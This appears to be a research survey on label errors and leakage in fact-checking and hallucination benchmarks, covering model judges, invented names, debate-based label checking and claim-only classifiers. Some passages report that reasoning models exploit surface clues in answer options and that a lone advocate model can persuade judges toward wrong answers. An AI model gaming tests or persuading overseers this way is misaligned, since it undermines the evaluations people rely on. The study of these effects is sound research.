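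Another experiment tested whether added details cause the false alarms. The researchers took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the part that answered the question. The model could not add, reword or reorder anything. People then checked the results without seeing the reference or the judge's label, and rejected two in which the core answer had changed. The remaining 138 answers shrank from an average of 48 words to 16.

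Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 73 of the 138 original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Shortening the answers removed 45 false alarms and introduced four. Additions therefore account for more than half of the false alarms in this sample.

Some of the deleted material was not factual, but remarks like a model's reminder that it is an AI with no personal opinions. The reference doesn't support those remarks either, but readers can see that they are harmless without outside knowledge. The experiment therefore shows the effect of extra text in general, and we can't tell from it how much of that effect came from true facts about the world.

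### How far the results carry

The references in these experiments were only a few words long. A source text may run to several pages and support far more of what a model is likely to write, so a faithfulness judge would probably reject a smaller share of individual claims. But a single unsupported claim is enough to reject a whole generated paragraph, so the size of the effect could be quite different for paragraphs. A judge that rejects true additions will still make errors mostly in one direction.

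The models that wrote the answers were small, and the annotator found errors in 38% to 51% of what each one wrote. A stronger model would probably add fewer false details, so a larger share of its unsupported additions would be true. The two criteria disagree on additions that are true but unsupported.

Every judge was measured against one person's labels, with no second person to settle doubtful cases. The researchers did not record how often that person needed outside sources. Of the 900 answers, 258 were cut off because the model reached a length limit, and most of these were answers to the misconception questions. Agreement was lower on the cut-off answers. For example, GPT-5.4's kappa under the factual-correctness prompt was 0.56 on them and 0.79 on complete answers.

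Even the answers that both annotators accepted contain details that are hard to verify. One correctly says that the Greeks and Romans painted their statues in bright colors, then adds that they used a technique called "flesh-toning", which the reference does not mention. If there was no technique of that name, the answer is wrong under the factual-correctness criterion and both annotators missed the error.

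### When faithfulness is the right criterion

Faithfulness is still a suitable measure when the task is to check a text against a given source. Someone who reads a summary of a contract wants to know what the contract contains. If the summary adds a rule that is true in law but absent from the contract, the reader may think the parties agreed to it. Valjakka and colleagues make the same exception for summaries and for answers drawn from retrieved documents. They object to benchmarks that are meant to measure factual correctness but take their labels from a judge that checks whether a source supports each claim.

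The same mismatch can occur when a model adds a true fact to a paragraph meant to be accurate. A builder can prevent it by giving the model, the annotators and the judge the same criterion.

### Grading the additions

Bao and colleagues went beyond simply accepting or rejecting unsupported additions. Their benchmark contains summaries of the same short passages by ten language models. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting such errors, marked every doubtful stretch of text and gave it one of the labels below. The examples are new and based on the invented Tolver text.

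| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Clearly unsupported, but world knowledge, common sense or logic backs it, and a reader would accept or welcome it | The library opened in 1911, before the First World War. |
| Questionable | People could disagree about whether it is an error | Pring resigned because the council would not replace the novels. |
| Unwanted, intrinsic | The passage contradicts it | The library moved to Mill Street in 1916. |
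| Unwanted, extrinsic | The passage does not support or imply it, and it is not factual | The library opened in 1911, during the First World War. |

A summary with no marked text was labeled "consistent". Any other summary was given the worst label that an annotator had given to any part of it. From worst to mildest, these labels were "unwanted", "questionable" and "benign".

Unlike a plain faithfulness label, the scheme separates true additions from false ones, but some claims fit it badly. "Pring had taught at a school in Tolver" is unsupported, and nobody can say whether it is factual, because Pring is invented. The same problem arises with real but obscure people. A true statement that contradicts the passage is also hard to classify. In an example from Bao and colleagues, the passage says water has a smell and the summary says water is odorless. They count the summary as unfaithful,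 but under their definitions the statement could be benign, because world knowledge supports it, or intrinsic, because the passage contradicts it.

Annotators found the middle labels hard to use. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.75 when they chose between "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.68 when "benign" counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third option. These figures appear to describe the labels after the annotators had discussed their disagreements, since agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as zero. The summaries were also unusually difficult, because the researchers had chosen passages whose summaries automatic detectors disagreed about.

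Which models looked best depended on whether questionable and benign additions counted as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote unwanted errors in 49% of its summaries, compared with 64% for Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model. Counting questionable and benign additions too, the figures were 84% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 79% for Phi-3-mini. The percentages imply 61 summaries per model, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nine fewer summaries with errors on the first count and three more on the second. A difference of three is too small to show that Phi-3-mini was more faithful, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet no longer had the advantage.

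The rule also matters for verifiers. When Bao and colleagues scored automatic detectors, they counted a summary as an error only if its label was "unwanted" or "questionable". A detector therefore lost credit if it rejected a summary for containing a benign addition. One of the detectors, MiniCheck, was trained to reject anything a document doesn't support. Its three versions scored between 50% and 55%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The choice of hard summaries probably explains most of this, since every detector scored below 58%, but the mismatch between MiniCheck's training and the scoring rule could have lowered its scores further.

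### Recent novels and changed names

Some test designers try to exclude outside knowledge entirely. Karpinska and colleagues did this by choosing mostly recent novels, whereas earlier tests used well-known novels that are freely available online, along with many summaries and articles about them.

The protection weakens with time, because a model trained in 2026 may have seen reviews, plot summaries or even copies of books from 2023 and 2024. A builder who relies on recent books has to keep replacing them with newer ones.

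General knowledge can also help models judge claims about new fiction. The six commercial models that Karpinska and colleagues tested got 56.4% of pairs right for historical novels, 46.8% for contemporary ones and 38.8% for speculative fiction, where the book has to explain the rules of its world. The researchers suggest that models can use what they know about the real world when a story is set there. The speculative novels were also the longest, and the claims about them may have been harder. But length can't explain the whole pattern, because the models did worse on the contemporary novels than on the historical ones, even though the contemporary novels were the shortest.

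Another approach is to change the names in a famous novel. ∞Bench, a set of tests on long texts, does this with the main characters and other central details. Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo excerpts from the altered novels, and it recognized the originals and identified what had changed. They mention this only in a footnote, without a success rate. But the result makes sense, because renaming the characters in a well-known book leaves its plot, setting and style in place.

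In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made much more thorough replacements, changing all the names, numbers and dates in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the new names, and the researchers searched Wikipedia and the web to check that they didn't belong to anything real. Rules kept each new version consistent. Events had to stay in the same order, and if a text reported fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

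Claude Opus 4.6 also drafted the rules, the questions and the answers. Fifteen people reviewed them, spending about two hours per document, and corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. Replacing details can itself create label errors, for example if a program changes a date but not the age that depends on it.

Each document had 12 questions and ten altered versions, so the researchers could compare a model's answers to the same question about real and invented details. All nine models did worse on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer had changed with the details. The largest drop for any question type was 15.7 points, for the small model OLMo 3 7B Instruct on questions that required inference but no arithmetic or dates.

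The models rarely gave the real answer they might have memorized, which would have been the typical mistake if they had been recalling facts about the original subject. Familiar material seems to make a text easier to reason about even when the model doesn't retrieve the answer from memory. Replacing names therefore removes the advantage of memorized answers but may also make the text harder to follow, so a lower score on the altered version does not measure how many answers the model had memorized.

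*SynthWorlds* (2025) uses a similar comparison to estimate how much stored knowledge contributes to a score. It pairs documents and tasks about real people and places with parallel ones about invented people and places. The estimate depends on the two versions being otherwise equally difficult, and Tighidet and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that they are.

### Invented people and places

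A builder can also use invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, included statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" in datasets about cities, medicines and word meanings. They labeled these statements neither true nor false, because a model that was not trained on the names should have too little evidence for either the statement or its denial. A reader could object that the statement is false because there is no such city. Providing a source text with the claim avoids this dispute, because a paragraph about Staakess can support or contradict a claim about it.

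A program produced the names by learning which letters tend to follow one another in real names and then generating new strings with the same patterns. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) reused the datasets in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* and describe how the names were screened against lists of real places, drugs, diseases and English words. They acknowledge that this screening can't guarantee that a string never appeared in a model's training data.

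Names made this way can also suggest things the source text doesn't state. The invented city Norminsk, for example, sounds Russian because many Russian place names end in "-sk", so a model might treat a claim that it has harsh winters as more plausible than the text warrants.

Other researchers test the names more directly. *Twin Worlds* (2026) describes asking each of the three models in its experiments what it knows about an invented name and whether the name is real. The name passes only if all three models answer that they don't recognize it. This catches names that a list of places or drugs would miss, but it relies on the models' own reports. A model could answer that it doesn't recognize a name and still associate it with a country or a profession.

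*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) instead reports searching the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for 1,000 sampled names per type of fact, half of them real. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name between zero and two times. However, a median of two means that at least half of the invented names of that type appeared in the collection. The search also provides little evidence about models trained on other, unpublished data.

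Invented names prevent a model from recalling facts about the person or place in the source text, but a model generating claims can still add facts about the real world. For example, it can write that the library in Tolver, an invented place, opened in the year of George V's coronation, and a verifier then needs to know when that was. Invented names also don't help a reader who doesn't know a term such as "clean sheet".

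## Using language models to check labels before release

Checking thousands of labels by hand is expensive, so many builders have another language model do it. The model usually receives the source text and a claim, without the intended label, and decides whether the claim is true. If its verdict matches the intended label, the builder keeps the claim. Otherwise, the builder drops it or sends it to a person. For example, the Tolver paragraph that moves the library "two years later" would stay in the dataset only if the checking model judged it false. Researchers also use this procedure to check datasets that others have published.

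The builder has to choose which models check the labels, what they see, whether they must all agree, and what happens to the claims they reject. Three projects made these choices differently. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) generated claims about official statistics. In *ClaimDB*, Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) generated claims about large databases. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) generated examples for training guardrails, which are small models that detect when a text breaks a given rule. These examples are mostly conversations and plans rather than claims about a source text, but their labels can go wrong in the same way.

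| | Devasier and colleagues | Theologitis and colleagues | Mazza and Levi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Two models, one of which wrote the claims | Three small models from companies other than the writer's | Two copies of the model that wrote the examples |
| What they see | The figures behind the claim | The intended label, and the short answer that the claim came from | The example and the rule, then arguments for the label if they don't both accept it |
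| When an item passes | Both answer "true" | No model objects | Both agree with the label in the same round |
| Rejected items | Dropped | Dropped | Rewritten and checked again |

Theologitis and colleagues showed the judges each claim's intended label, so a judge may have gone along with it. They also told the judges to answer "no" when unsure, because they wanted to catch as many of the claims that people would reject as possible.

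### What a rejection means

Devasier and colleagues worked with 434 tables from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The tables average nearly 600,000 rows, so a program picked out notable figures for Qwen3, a language model, to turn into sentences. Qwen3 and a second model, Llama 3.3, then judged about 104,000 of these claims "true", "false" or "not enough information". In 16% of cases, at least one model failed to confirm the claim.

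The researchers looked at 100 claims and usually traced the failure to how they had presented the data to the judges. Claims about steady trends, such as a figure that rose every year for nine years, were the worst affected, and both judges confirmed only 75% of them. The program had selected only the first and last years of each trend, which probably explains many of the rejections, because the judges could not confirm a steady trend from those two years alone. When Qwen3 answered "false", the cause was mostly rounding, which the researchers had allowed so that the sentences would sound natural.

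The published counts also suggest that few of the rejected claims were false. One of the two judges answered "true" for 71% of them, and both answered "false" for less than 3%.

The share of rejections that are correct depends on how many labels were bad to begin with. *VisionFoundry* (2026), a paper on generating pictures to match written statements, reports an unusually complete audit, in which people examined 140 pictures, including those that a model had rejected. One of the 100 accepted pictures was wrong, as were 30 of the 40 rejected ones. The filter cut the share of wrong pictures from 22% to 1%, and three quarters of its rejections were correct. But if a filter with the same error rates checked claims of which only 2% had bad labels, more than four fifths of its rejections would be mistakes.

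Something similar probably happened in ClaimDB. The judges disputed the labels of 5.6% of the claims. Human annotators checked a test sample of 150 and found no wrong verdicts, which puts the upper limit for the rate of such errors at about 2%. If that sample was representative, well over half of the disputed labels were correct. Theologitis and colleagues deliberately accepted the loss of correctly labelled claims. They removed about 14% of their claims in total, including some with other faults, such as references to an unseen question.

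A model tends to dispute the claims that models find hard, so dropping disputed claims does more harm than losing correctly labeled claims at random, which would do little. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) measures the effect on pairs of sentences that test grammar. Among pairs whose labels people supported, those that a model filter flagged were 18.9 percentage points harder for language models than the rest. Filtering with a model raised the tested models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than random filtering did. A builder who drops every disputed claim therefore gets cleaner labels and an easier test, and can't tell from the scores alone how much each changed them.

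### What gets through

A judge's acceptance is also weaker evidence that a label is right than it may seem. In Devasier and colleagues' study, native speakers rated 317 claims that both judges had accepted. They rated 9% to 13% of the English, Chinese and Spanish claims "bad". For Hindi the figure was 34%, although the researchers later decided that some of the complaints were minor. The speakers were rating general quality, so these figures probably overstate the rate of wrong labels.

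The two judges did not check the dataset's false claims, which a program made afterwards by altering the accepted ones, for example by multiplying a number or moving a year. Some of these edits can leave a claim true. If unemployment rose every year from 2005 to 2014, the claim is still true when the program moves the starting year to 2008.

The errors that pass a model's check tend to be small. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a blind review in which experts found five errors among 100 claims that a model had accepted. None was a fabrication. One error, which appeared in two answers, gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. The error rate among accepted claims was 3.2% after adjusting for how the researchers drew the sample. People who build subtly false claims can expect their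 own mistakes to be small too, because a planted error that narrowly fails to make a claim false is just as hard to notice.

A second model helped locate these errors. The experts found that 27.3% of the accepted claims it disputed were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the others. The 27.3% figure seems to come from only 11 claims, so the real rate could be from about 6% to 61%. Even at 6%, a reviewer would find more errors by checking disputed claims than by checking the same number of claims picked at random.

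High overall agreement with people can hide poor detection, because when nearly all labels are right, a checker that approves almost everything agrees with people almost all the time. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, the models matched the human majority on about 94% to 95% of the pairs in one grammar test, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs that the check was meant to find, while a single person caught 47%. ClaimDB's judges caught all four faulty claims in a test sample of 150, but none of the four had a wrong verdict, so the test couldn't measure how well the judges detect wrong verdicts.

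### An advocate for the intended label

Mazza and Levi added a debate to the check. A model called the advocate always defends the intended label. Two judges, one told to be lenient and the other strict, have up to two rounds to agree with it. If they don't, the generating model reads their objections and rewrites the example. GPT-5-mini filled every role.

The process caught clear mistakes. One example was supposed to show a chatbot that does not reveal employees' locations, but the chatbot listed the names and coordinates of three technicians. Both judges rejected the label in both rounds, and in the rewritten version the chatbot gave only the coordinates of service centers.

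Rewriting can also make an example easier. Another conversation concerned a rule about repeated messages. In it, a customer asks whether adding bets raises a payout, whether adding them lowers it, and whether removing them lowers it. The judges couldn't agree on whether the customer had asked the same question three times. The rewritten version drops one of the three questions and ends with an unrelated one, which removes the ambiguity and most of the difficulty.

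To test the debate, Mazza and Levi trained small models on data made in three ways and scored them on two test sets.

| Training data | Accuracy on human-curated test | Accuracy on generated test |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by debate | 85% | 99% |
| Unchecked | 58% | 65% |
| Criticized and revised by a single model | 53% | 65% |

The gain is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate its cause, because the unchecked data lacked all three of the judges, the arguments and the rewriting. Mazza and Levi did not test two judges without an advocate, so the ordinary blind check may account for most of the gain.

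An advocate who never gives up might also talk the judges into accepting a wrong label. In the printed prompts, the judges see only the example and the rule in the first round, and read the other participants' arguments in the second. The advocate can therefore affect only the examples that failed the first round. One of these was an explanation of how vaccine additives work, with the intended label "not health advice". A judge who had disagreed with the label accepted it after reading the arguments, which it called "persuasive". That switch seems right. Arguments can also turn a judge against the advocate. One judge had accepted a plan but changed its verdict after the other judge pointed out that the plan used a tool missing from the permitted list.

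Experiments give some reason to worry about relying on a single advocate. Carro and colleagues had a model argue for one of two answers, sometimes the wrong one. People judged 51% of the questions correctly before the exchange and 49% after it, whereas a debate between two opposed models raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a single advocate raised confidence about twice as much as a debate did among some judges who stayed wrong about COVID-19 claims. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges chose wrongly in 22% of sessions with one advocate and 12% of debates, often because an advocate for the wrong answer quoted the text selectively. Selective quotation should work less well in BARRED, where the judges can read the whole example. BARRED's advocate is also right more often than not, if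 most intended labels are correct.

But the examples that reach the second round are the doubtful ones. Suppose half of them have bad labels, and the advocate persuades the judges to accept 60% of the good labels and 40% of the bad ones. Then 40% of the examples accepted in that round are mislabeled. A builder can check for this by recording the round in which each example passed and having people review the later ones separately.

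### Random errors and errors that depend on the item

Language models are most likely to mislabel hard or ambiguous claims, but the simplest calculations assume that errors are random. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trivia+, a dataset that allows a comparison. It contains 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from reference texts. Up to six people labeled each sentence, and an answer counts as unfaithful if the majority label for any of its sentences is "contradicted" or "not mentioned".

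Alongside these human labels, Chen and colleagues released four sets of labels with deliberate errors. One contains the verdicts of a model judge, about 25% of which differ from the human labels. Two others use annotators' votes that the majority had overruled. One of these takes all the dissenting votes of particular annotators, and the other takes dissenting votes at random. For the last set, the researchers flipped labels at random. They aimed for 15% errors in every set except the model judge's. The table shows how accurate three detectors appear when scored against each set. The first two detectors seem to use the same model as the judge, with a modified prompt.

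| Answer key | Judge's model, with three worked examples | Judge's model, with an optimized prompt | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73.8% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Model judge's labels | 93.0% | 91.3% | 68.5% |
| Particular annotators' dissenting votes | 71.6% | 69.9% | 71.6% |
| Randomly picked dissenting votes | 68.4% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| Random flips | 65.6% | 64.8% | 60.5% |

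The first detector is about one point better than the fine-tuned model when scored against the human labels, but more than 24 points better when scored against the model judge's labels. The formula for shared errors, *a* − *e* + 2*s*, implies that the first detector repeated about 88% of the judge's mistakes.

Randomly flipping labels lowered the detector's score to 65.6%, close to the 66.7% that the formula for independent errors predicts. Dissenting votes lowered it less, probably because people tend to disagree about the same answers detectors get wrong. On those answers, a detector can match a wrong label by making the same mistake as the annotator.

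The human labels are imperfect too. Individual annotators were only about 77% accurate after training, according to the researchers' own audit, and agreement among three annotators was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the judge's verdicts that were counted as errors may therefore be correct.

The type of error made less difference in training. Models fine-tuned on any of the four flawed sets scored between 0.63 and 0.64 on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, compared with 0.66 after training on human labels. The training results show no clear difference between item-dependent and random errors, although the paper's introduction describes item-dependent errors as significantly more harmful.

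A builder might test a filter by flipping some human-verified labels and counting how many flips the checking model catches. Given these results, the model would probably catch a larger share of those flips than of a generating model's mistakes, because most flips would fall on easy claims.

### The circularity objection

Using a model to check a difficult benchmark can seem circular, because a model that could reliably check the labels could also do the task, and then the benchmark wouldn't be difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged only about 40% of NoCha's pairs correctly, so its judgment of a NoCha label would be weak evidence of whether the label is right.

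This strict form of the objection is too strong, because even a poor checker can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and a model judges 75% of claims correctly. If its errors are independent of the label errors, keeping only the claims where it agrees with the label cuts the label error rate to 1.7%, although it discards more than a quarter of the dataset. The more serious objection is that the model may repeat the label errors. If it repeats four fifths of them, with the same overall accuracy, 5.1% of the remaining labels are wrong, so filtering doesn't reduce the error rate.

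Adding more models doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would carry the same information:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more such judges can't raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

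When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. They were less reliable when they disagreed, with the majority wrong on 37% of those items. Kohli chose many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the 9.1% probably have no clearly right answer.

Errors were almost as correlated between judges from different companies (about 0.39 on average) as between judges from the same company (about 0.44), and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger correlation among newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Wrong reference labels could account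 for part of this, because when a label is wrong, all the judges who answer correctly are marked wrong.

Combining strong and weak models makes their errors more independent but does not always make the verdicts more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models above.

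### Giving the checker an easier task

The best reply to the circularity objection is that checking a label can be an easier task than the one the tested systems face. ClaimDB's databases hold 4.6 million records on average, and a tested system has to write queries to find the evidence. The judges received the question and its short answer along with the claim and its intended label, so they didn't have to search the database. A version of Mistral Small, one of the three judges, scored 39% on the benchmark itself, where guessing would score 33%. Checking a claim about the five cities with the lowest school enrollment against a list of those cities is much easier.

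*Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) describes the same approach for questions that require searching through documents. A checking model receives the documents containing the evidence, and the builders reject the question if the model still can't find the intended answer. To check a claim drawn from a long text, the model can read the excerpt the claim came from. To check a planted error, it can compare the altered claim with the original.

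Checking labels against shorter material works only if that material is correct. If a ClaimDB question is about the mayor of Seattle but the query behind the stored answer looked up Portland's, every judge will approve claims that are wrong about Seattle. Theologitis and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing their test claims from a part of the source data that other researchers had already cleaned. GPT-4o checked CLIPPER's claims against outlines instead of the novels, so its check had the same weakness.

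The excerpt must also contain everything relevant to the claim. No single passage can establish that a character never returns home, because her return could be described anywhere in the text. It is difficult to confirm that the source text doesn't support a claim for the same reason.

A record of the edit doesn't establish that the edited claim is false, because the original and edited claims can both be true. For example, changing "France borders Switzerland" to "Austria borders Switzerland" produces another true claim. Comparing the two versions also doesn't reveal an accidental error elsewhere in the paragraph.

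Some claims are hard to check even with the right material. A model given every page on which Anne refuses a proposal still has to decide whether she loved Gilbert at the time, and careful readers disagree about that.

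## Tests that see the claim but not the source

Even if every label in a dataset is right, a system may be able to work out the labels from the claims alone. Suppose a model made most of its false claims about Tolver by adding "not" or "never", as in "Pring did not resign." A program that answered "false" whenever a claim contained either word would score well without reading the source text. This is *surface leakage*, where differences in wording or length reveal the label without any check of the content.

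A researcher can test for clues in the claims themselves by hiding the source text, training a simple classifier on some of the claims and their labels, and measuring how well it predicts the labels of the rest. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC means that a system could pass the benchmark without checking any claim against its source, though a particular system may not be using the clues.

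### Clues in human and model writing

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this kind of test on SNLI, a dataset built from photo captions. Crowd workers had read each caption and written one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A classifier that saw only the workers' sentences chose the right label 67% of the time, about twice the score from always choosing the most common label. The workers had fallen into habits that made the labels easier to guess. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, the false sentence contains "not", and the possibly true one adds the motive that she is providing for her family.

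Negation also helped predict the label in FEVER, the collection of altered Wikipedia sentences that Atanasova and colleagues used. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of the uses of "did not" in FEVER's training data were in refuted claims. Their claim-only classifier scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It may have used world knowledge as well as wording, so they trained a simpler classifier with and without word representations learned from other text. That classifier scored 57.3% with them and 54.1% without, which suggests that wording mattered more.

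Claims written by language models can contain more clues to their labels than claims written by people. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4 and two other models. Claim-only classifiers scored 86% to 96% on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on the crowd workers'. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its false sentences.

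Proebsting and Poliak also checked 300 labels from each set by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the crowd workers', a difference too small to show which were better. GPT-4's set leaked the most even though its labels were about as good as the human ones, so checking the labels alone would not have revealed the leak.

### The dispute over TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced 817 questions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. One widely used version gives each question a true answer and several false ones. The questions have no source text, so a claim-only test hides the question instead.

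*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, January 2025) showed that simple tricks could often find the true answer without the question. For a question about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", the options include smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be right, so both must be wrong. In other questions, the true answer is the odd one out. Combining the tricks would give 79.6% accuracy in theory, and a program that used a language model to apply them reached about two thirds.

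The benchmark's creators had seen a draft of the critique. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released a version with one true and one false answer per question, similar in length and format where possible. They doubted that models had exploited the flaw, because nearly every model they tested scored higher on the new version, which has no extra options to exploit. The higher scores are weak evidence, because random guessing gets 50% right with two options and only about 22% on the questions TurnTrout analyzed.

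The two-choice version has no odd one out, but a model can still often pick the correct answer without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on half of the answer pairs, without the questions, and it chose correctly in 83% of the others. Some of that success may come from facts the model had already learned. For example, the answer "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system" makes sense without the question, and the model may already have learned that it is true.

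The same doubt applies whenever the classifier is a capable model. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. The model was right on 81.0% of them without evidence and 87.3% with the correct evidence, a difference of four claims. The researchers had not trained it on the dataset's labels, so it was probably relying on facts from its earlier training. A high claim-only score on claims about an invented town would point more clearly to the way the claims are written.

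Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, avoided the problem by giving their classifier only six numbers for each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

The classifier correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers in the 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.715. Negation was the main clue. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and removing the two negation features lowered the AUC to 0.592.

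In FEVER a negation suggests that a claim is false, but in TruthfulQA it suggests that an answer is true, because the truth about a misconception is often "no" or "nothing happens". A system that tends to say no will therefore look more truthful on TruthfulQA than it is.

Newer models may be better at using clues in the options. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the answer options. Models trained to reason at length were especially good at using the options, and sometimes scored much higher with them than without them. Making the false options harder did not reliably fix this.

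### Long false answers

Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other datasets. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | What it contains | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Short reference answers and false answers by ChatGPT | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Medical conclusions and false answers by a language model | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two-choice | True answers and common misconceptions | 0.715 |
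| SNLI | Sentences by crowd workers about photo captions | 0.591 |
| FEVER | Claims that people wrote from Wikipedia | 0.578 |
| VitaminC | Claims paired with differing versions of the evidence | 0.550 |

HaluEval's leak comes mostly from answer length. Without word count and the two related features, the AUC falls from 0.973 to 0.544. The final false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. The questions come with short correct answers, such as "U.S. Highway 60". *HaluEval* (2023) explains that ChatGPT wrote two false answers by different methods and then selected the more plausible one. This selection can't remove the length difference if both false answers are full sentences.

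TurnTrout's critique had already warned against using HaluEval. A rule that labels every answer longer than 27 characters false is right on 93.3% of the dataset's question-answering examples. GPT-3.5 was right on only 62.6%, even though it was given the question and background information. A developer who trained a verifier on these examples could easily end up with one that rejects long answers.

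HaluBench, a later benchmark, has the same flaw because it takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA and keeps the original labels. On those examples, Namjoo and colleagues' classifier reached an AUC of 0.971 without the question or the source text.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that models' wrong answers to questions tend to be longer than their right ones, so a verifier could reasonably give length some weight. But HaluEval compares ChatGPT's sentences with reference answers from another source, and much of the length gap probably reflects the difference in writers. MedHallu has the same design. A builder can reduce the risk of such a gap by having one model write both the true and false versions in the same style, as Scirè and colleagues did for LLM-Oasis.

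### Pruning a leaky dataset

Namjoo and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, Audit-Prune, that removes the pairs contributing most to the leak. The example below uses four pairs of claims about Tolver and only two features, the number of negations and the number of words. Each difference is the true claim's count minus the false claim's.

| Pair | True claim | False claim | Negations | Words | Score |
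|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pring resigned in 1920. | Pring did not resign in 1920. | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| B | The library opened above the fish market. | The library never opened above the fish market. | −1 | −1 | 2.5 |
| C | Pring was not paid. | Pring was paid. | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| D | The library moved in 1919. | The library moved in 1916. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

1. **Find the overall pattern.** The average differences are −0.25 negations and −0.5 words, so false claims have more of both.
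2. **Fit the classifier.** Its weights measure how much it relies on each feature. Suppose they are 2 for each negation and 0.5 for each word. The real algorithm first puts the features on a common scale.
3. **Score each pair.** Multiply each difference by its weight, ignoring signs, and add up the results. Only differences in the same direction as the average count. Pair A scores 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. Pair C scores zero because it goes against the pattern and so helps to hide the labels.
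4. **Remove the pair with the highest score, then recalculate everything.** Without pair A, the average differences are both zero, so neither feature favors a label.
5. **Stop when the AUC is at or below a chosen limit.** Otherwise, return to step 3 with the new averages and weights.
6. **Try to restore the removed pairs.** Any pair that can return without pushing the AUC over the limit goes back in. Pair A would bring the imbalance back, so it stays out.

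With a limit of 0.53, the algorithm kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs and reduced the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. It recalculated the pairs' scores after each removal. When the researchers instead scored the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. The algorithm's last step saved 89 pairs.

They then compared how 14 openly available models ranked on the full and pruned sets. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 means the same order. Randomly chosen sets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set, so pruning changed the ranking only a little more than removing pairs at random would.

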